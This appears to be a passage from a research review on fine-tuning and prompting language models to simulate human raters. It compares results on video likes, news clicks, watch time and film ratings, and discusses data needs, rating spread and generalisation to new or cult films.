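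The gain from training did not extend to every kind of behaviour:

| | Chance | Claude Sonnet, asked | Qwen 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes on short videos, with descriptions of frames | 50% | 58.0% | 78.0% |
| News clicks, with the reader's history | 22% | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| Watch time, without the viewer's history | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Watch time, with the viewer's history | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |

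The news-click task is the most relevant to individual taste, because it involved predicting which article a particular reader chose. In a first sample of 1,000 cases, adding the reader's past clicks improved both the trained and the prompted model by about nine points. In a second sample of 3,000, the trained model had no advantage over the prompted one. Past clicks therefore improved predictions of a reader's choice much more than training did.

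Watch time was hard to predict for every method. The models had only short text captions, and whether someone keeps watching a video may depend on things a caption leaves out. The trained model also does not seem to have learned to use the viewing history, since the same history helped Sonnet by about six points.

### Fine-tuning on ratings of creative work

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on ratings of films, books, music or art and then reported the spread of the model's ratings for each work. The existing studies mostly report average error. *Personas within Parameters* (2025), for example, describes small models tuned on the MovieLens histories of 200 users, whom the researchers grouped into four personas, and reports how far the models' ratings are from the real ones. Bougie and colleagues also compared the distribution of AlignUSER's ratings with that of real ratings,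 but only for all films combined.

Simulated reviewers can have a lower average error when their ratings are less diverse. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes simulated Amazon book reviewers who almost never gave fewer than three stars. Their error was low because a reviewer who stays near the average rarely makes a large mistake, but their ratings were distributed very differently from people's.

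The most promising results for films come from correcting a panel's answers afterwards. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a new film that no real viewer has rated. Digital twins of real viewers rate the new film and many older ones, and an ordinary statistical model learns to predict the twins' ratings of the new film from their ratings of the older ones. It might find, for instance, that twins who like *Alien* tend to like the new film. Applying the model to the real viewers' own ratings of the older films then predicts how they would rate the new one. A twin's ratings can differ from its viewer's and still help, as long as the relationships between ratings of different films are realistic.

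Fan and colleagues tested this on 500 MovieLens users and 250 films. They had GPT-4.1 mini play each user, based on that user's ratings of 250 other films. They computed the correlation between predicted and real ratings separately for each film, so predicting a film's average rating correctly could not raise the score.

| | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Twins alone | 0.349 |
| Twins with up to 249 more of the person's ratings in the prompt | 0.406 |
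| Twins corrected with the same ratings | 0.516 |

The last two methods used the same human data, but the correction worked much better than the prompt. Part of the correlation may be leniency, which Fan and colleagues didn't subtract. Predictions this uncertain should also vary less than real ratings. If each is a sensible best guess, the spread ratio would be about 0.5, so a panel's maker would have to add the missing variation back.

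A second version of the method predicts the whole distribution of ratings for a new film. It weights the twins to reproduce the known distributions for older films, then applies the same weights to the new one. On film ratings and opinion polls, this cut four measures of error by 46% to 57%. This is the closest anyone has come to restoring the spread of opinion about a single film, though the method reweights the judges rather than fine-tuning them.

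### Data needs and new works

Fine-tuning needs thousands of examples, not millions. Suh and colleagues got 72% to 78% of their improvement from a quarter of their data, and progress was slow after that. They estimate that one model would need 25 times as much data to cut its error from 0.096 to 0.07, which is still more than twice the error of a fresh sample of people. Jung and An's 8B model reached 77.8% with 1,884 headline tests, 84.5% with 3,768 and 86.5% with all 7,537. *Mirroring Users* (2025) reports that 10,000 examples gave the best balance between quality and cost for a simulator trained on recommendation data.

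The number of films probably matters more than the number of ratings. A hundred ratings are enough to estimate the share of people who love a film to within about five percentage points, and a million more would still give the model only one distribution to learn from. The MovieLens data that Fan and colleagues used contain 20 million ratings but only 27,000 films, and far fewer will be cult or polarizing.

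How well the training carries over to new material varies a great deal. Suh and colleagues' models generalised to new topics, new groups and another organisation's survey. Jung and An removed every headline with a question mark from the training data of one 8B model, and its accuracy on such headlines didn't change. Training it only on headlines from before mid-2013 and testing it on those from 2015 lowered its accuracy by about four points, at least partly because it had less training data. But all of these headlines came from one website with a consistent style.

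In the social-science experiments that Ahn and colleagues examined, a model fine-tuned on 170 studies explained 7.57% of the differences between people in those studies, but only 0.73% in 40 new ones, less than the 1.77% explained by an untuned model. A second version, tuned on comparisons between better and worse answers, explained 1.83% in the new studies, barely more than the untuned model. A film panel could fail in the same way, by learning who liked the films in its training data without learning why.

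Tests on well-known films can hide this failure. Fan and colleagues chose the films with the fewest missing ratings, which are probably famous, and GPT-4.1 mini's training data may have included a great deal about who likes them. For an unreleased film, the model would have only a synopsis or a script. Jung and An checked for a similar problem by giving their 8B model the first half of each of 600 headlines. It completed only one word for word, so it had probably not memorised the archive. Studies using films need a stricter check, with test films released after the model's training ended.

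Cult films are the hardest case for a fine-tuned panel. They are rare in the training data and often unlike any earlier film, and the usual training penalty for failing to predict that a few people will love them is small.
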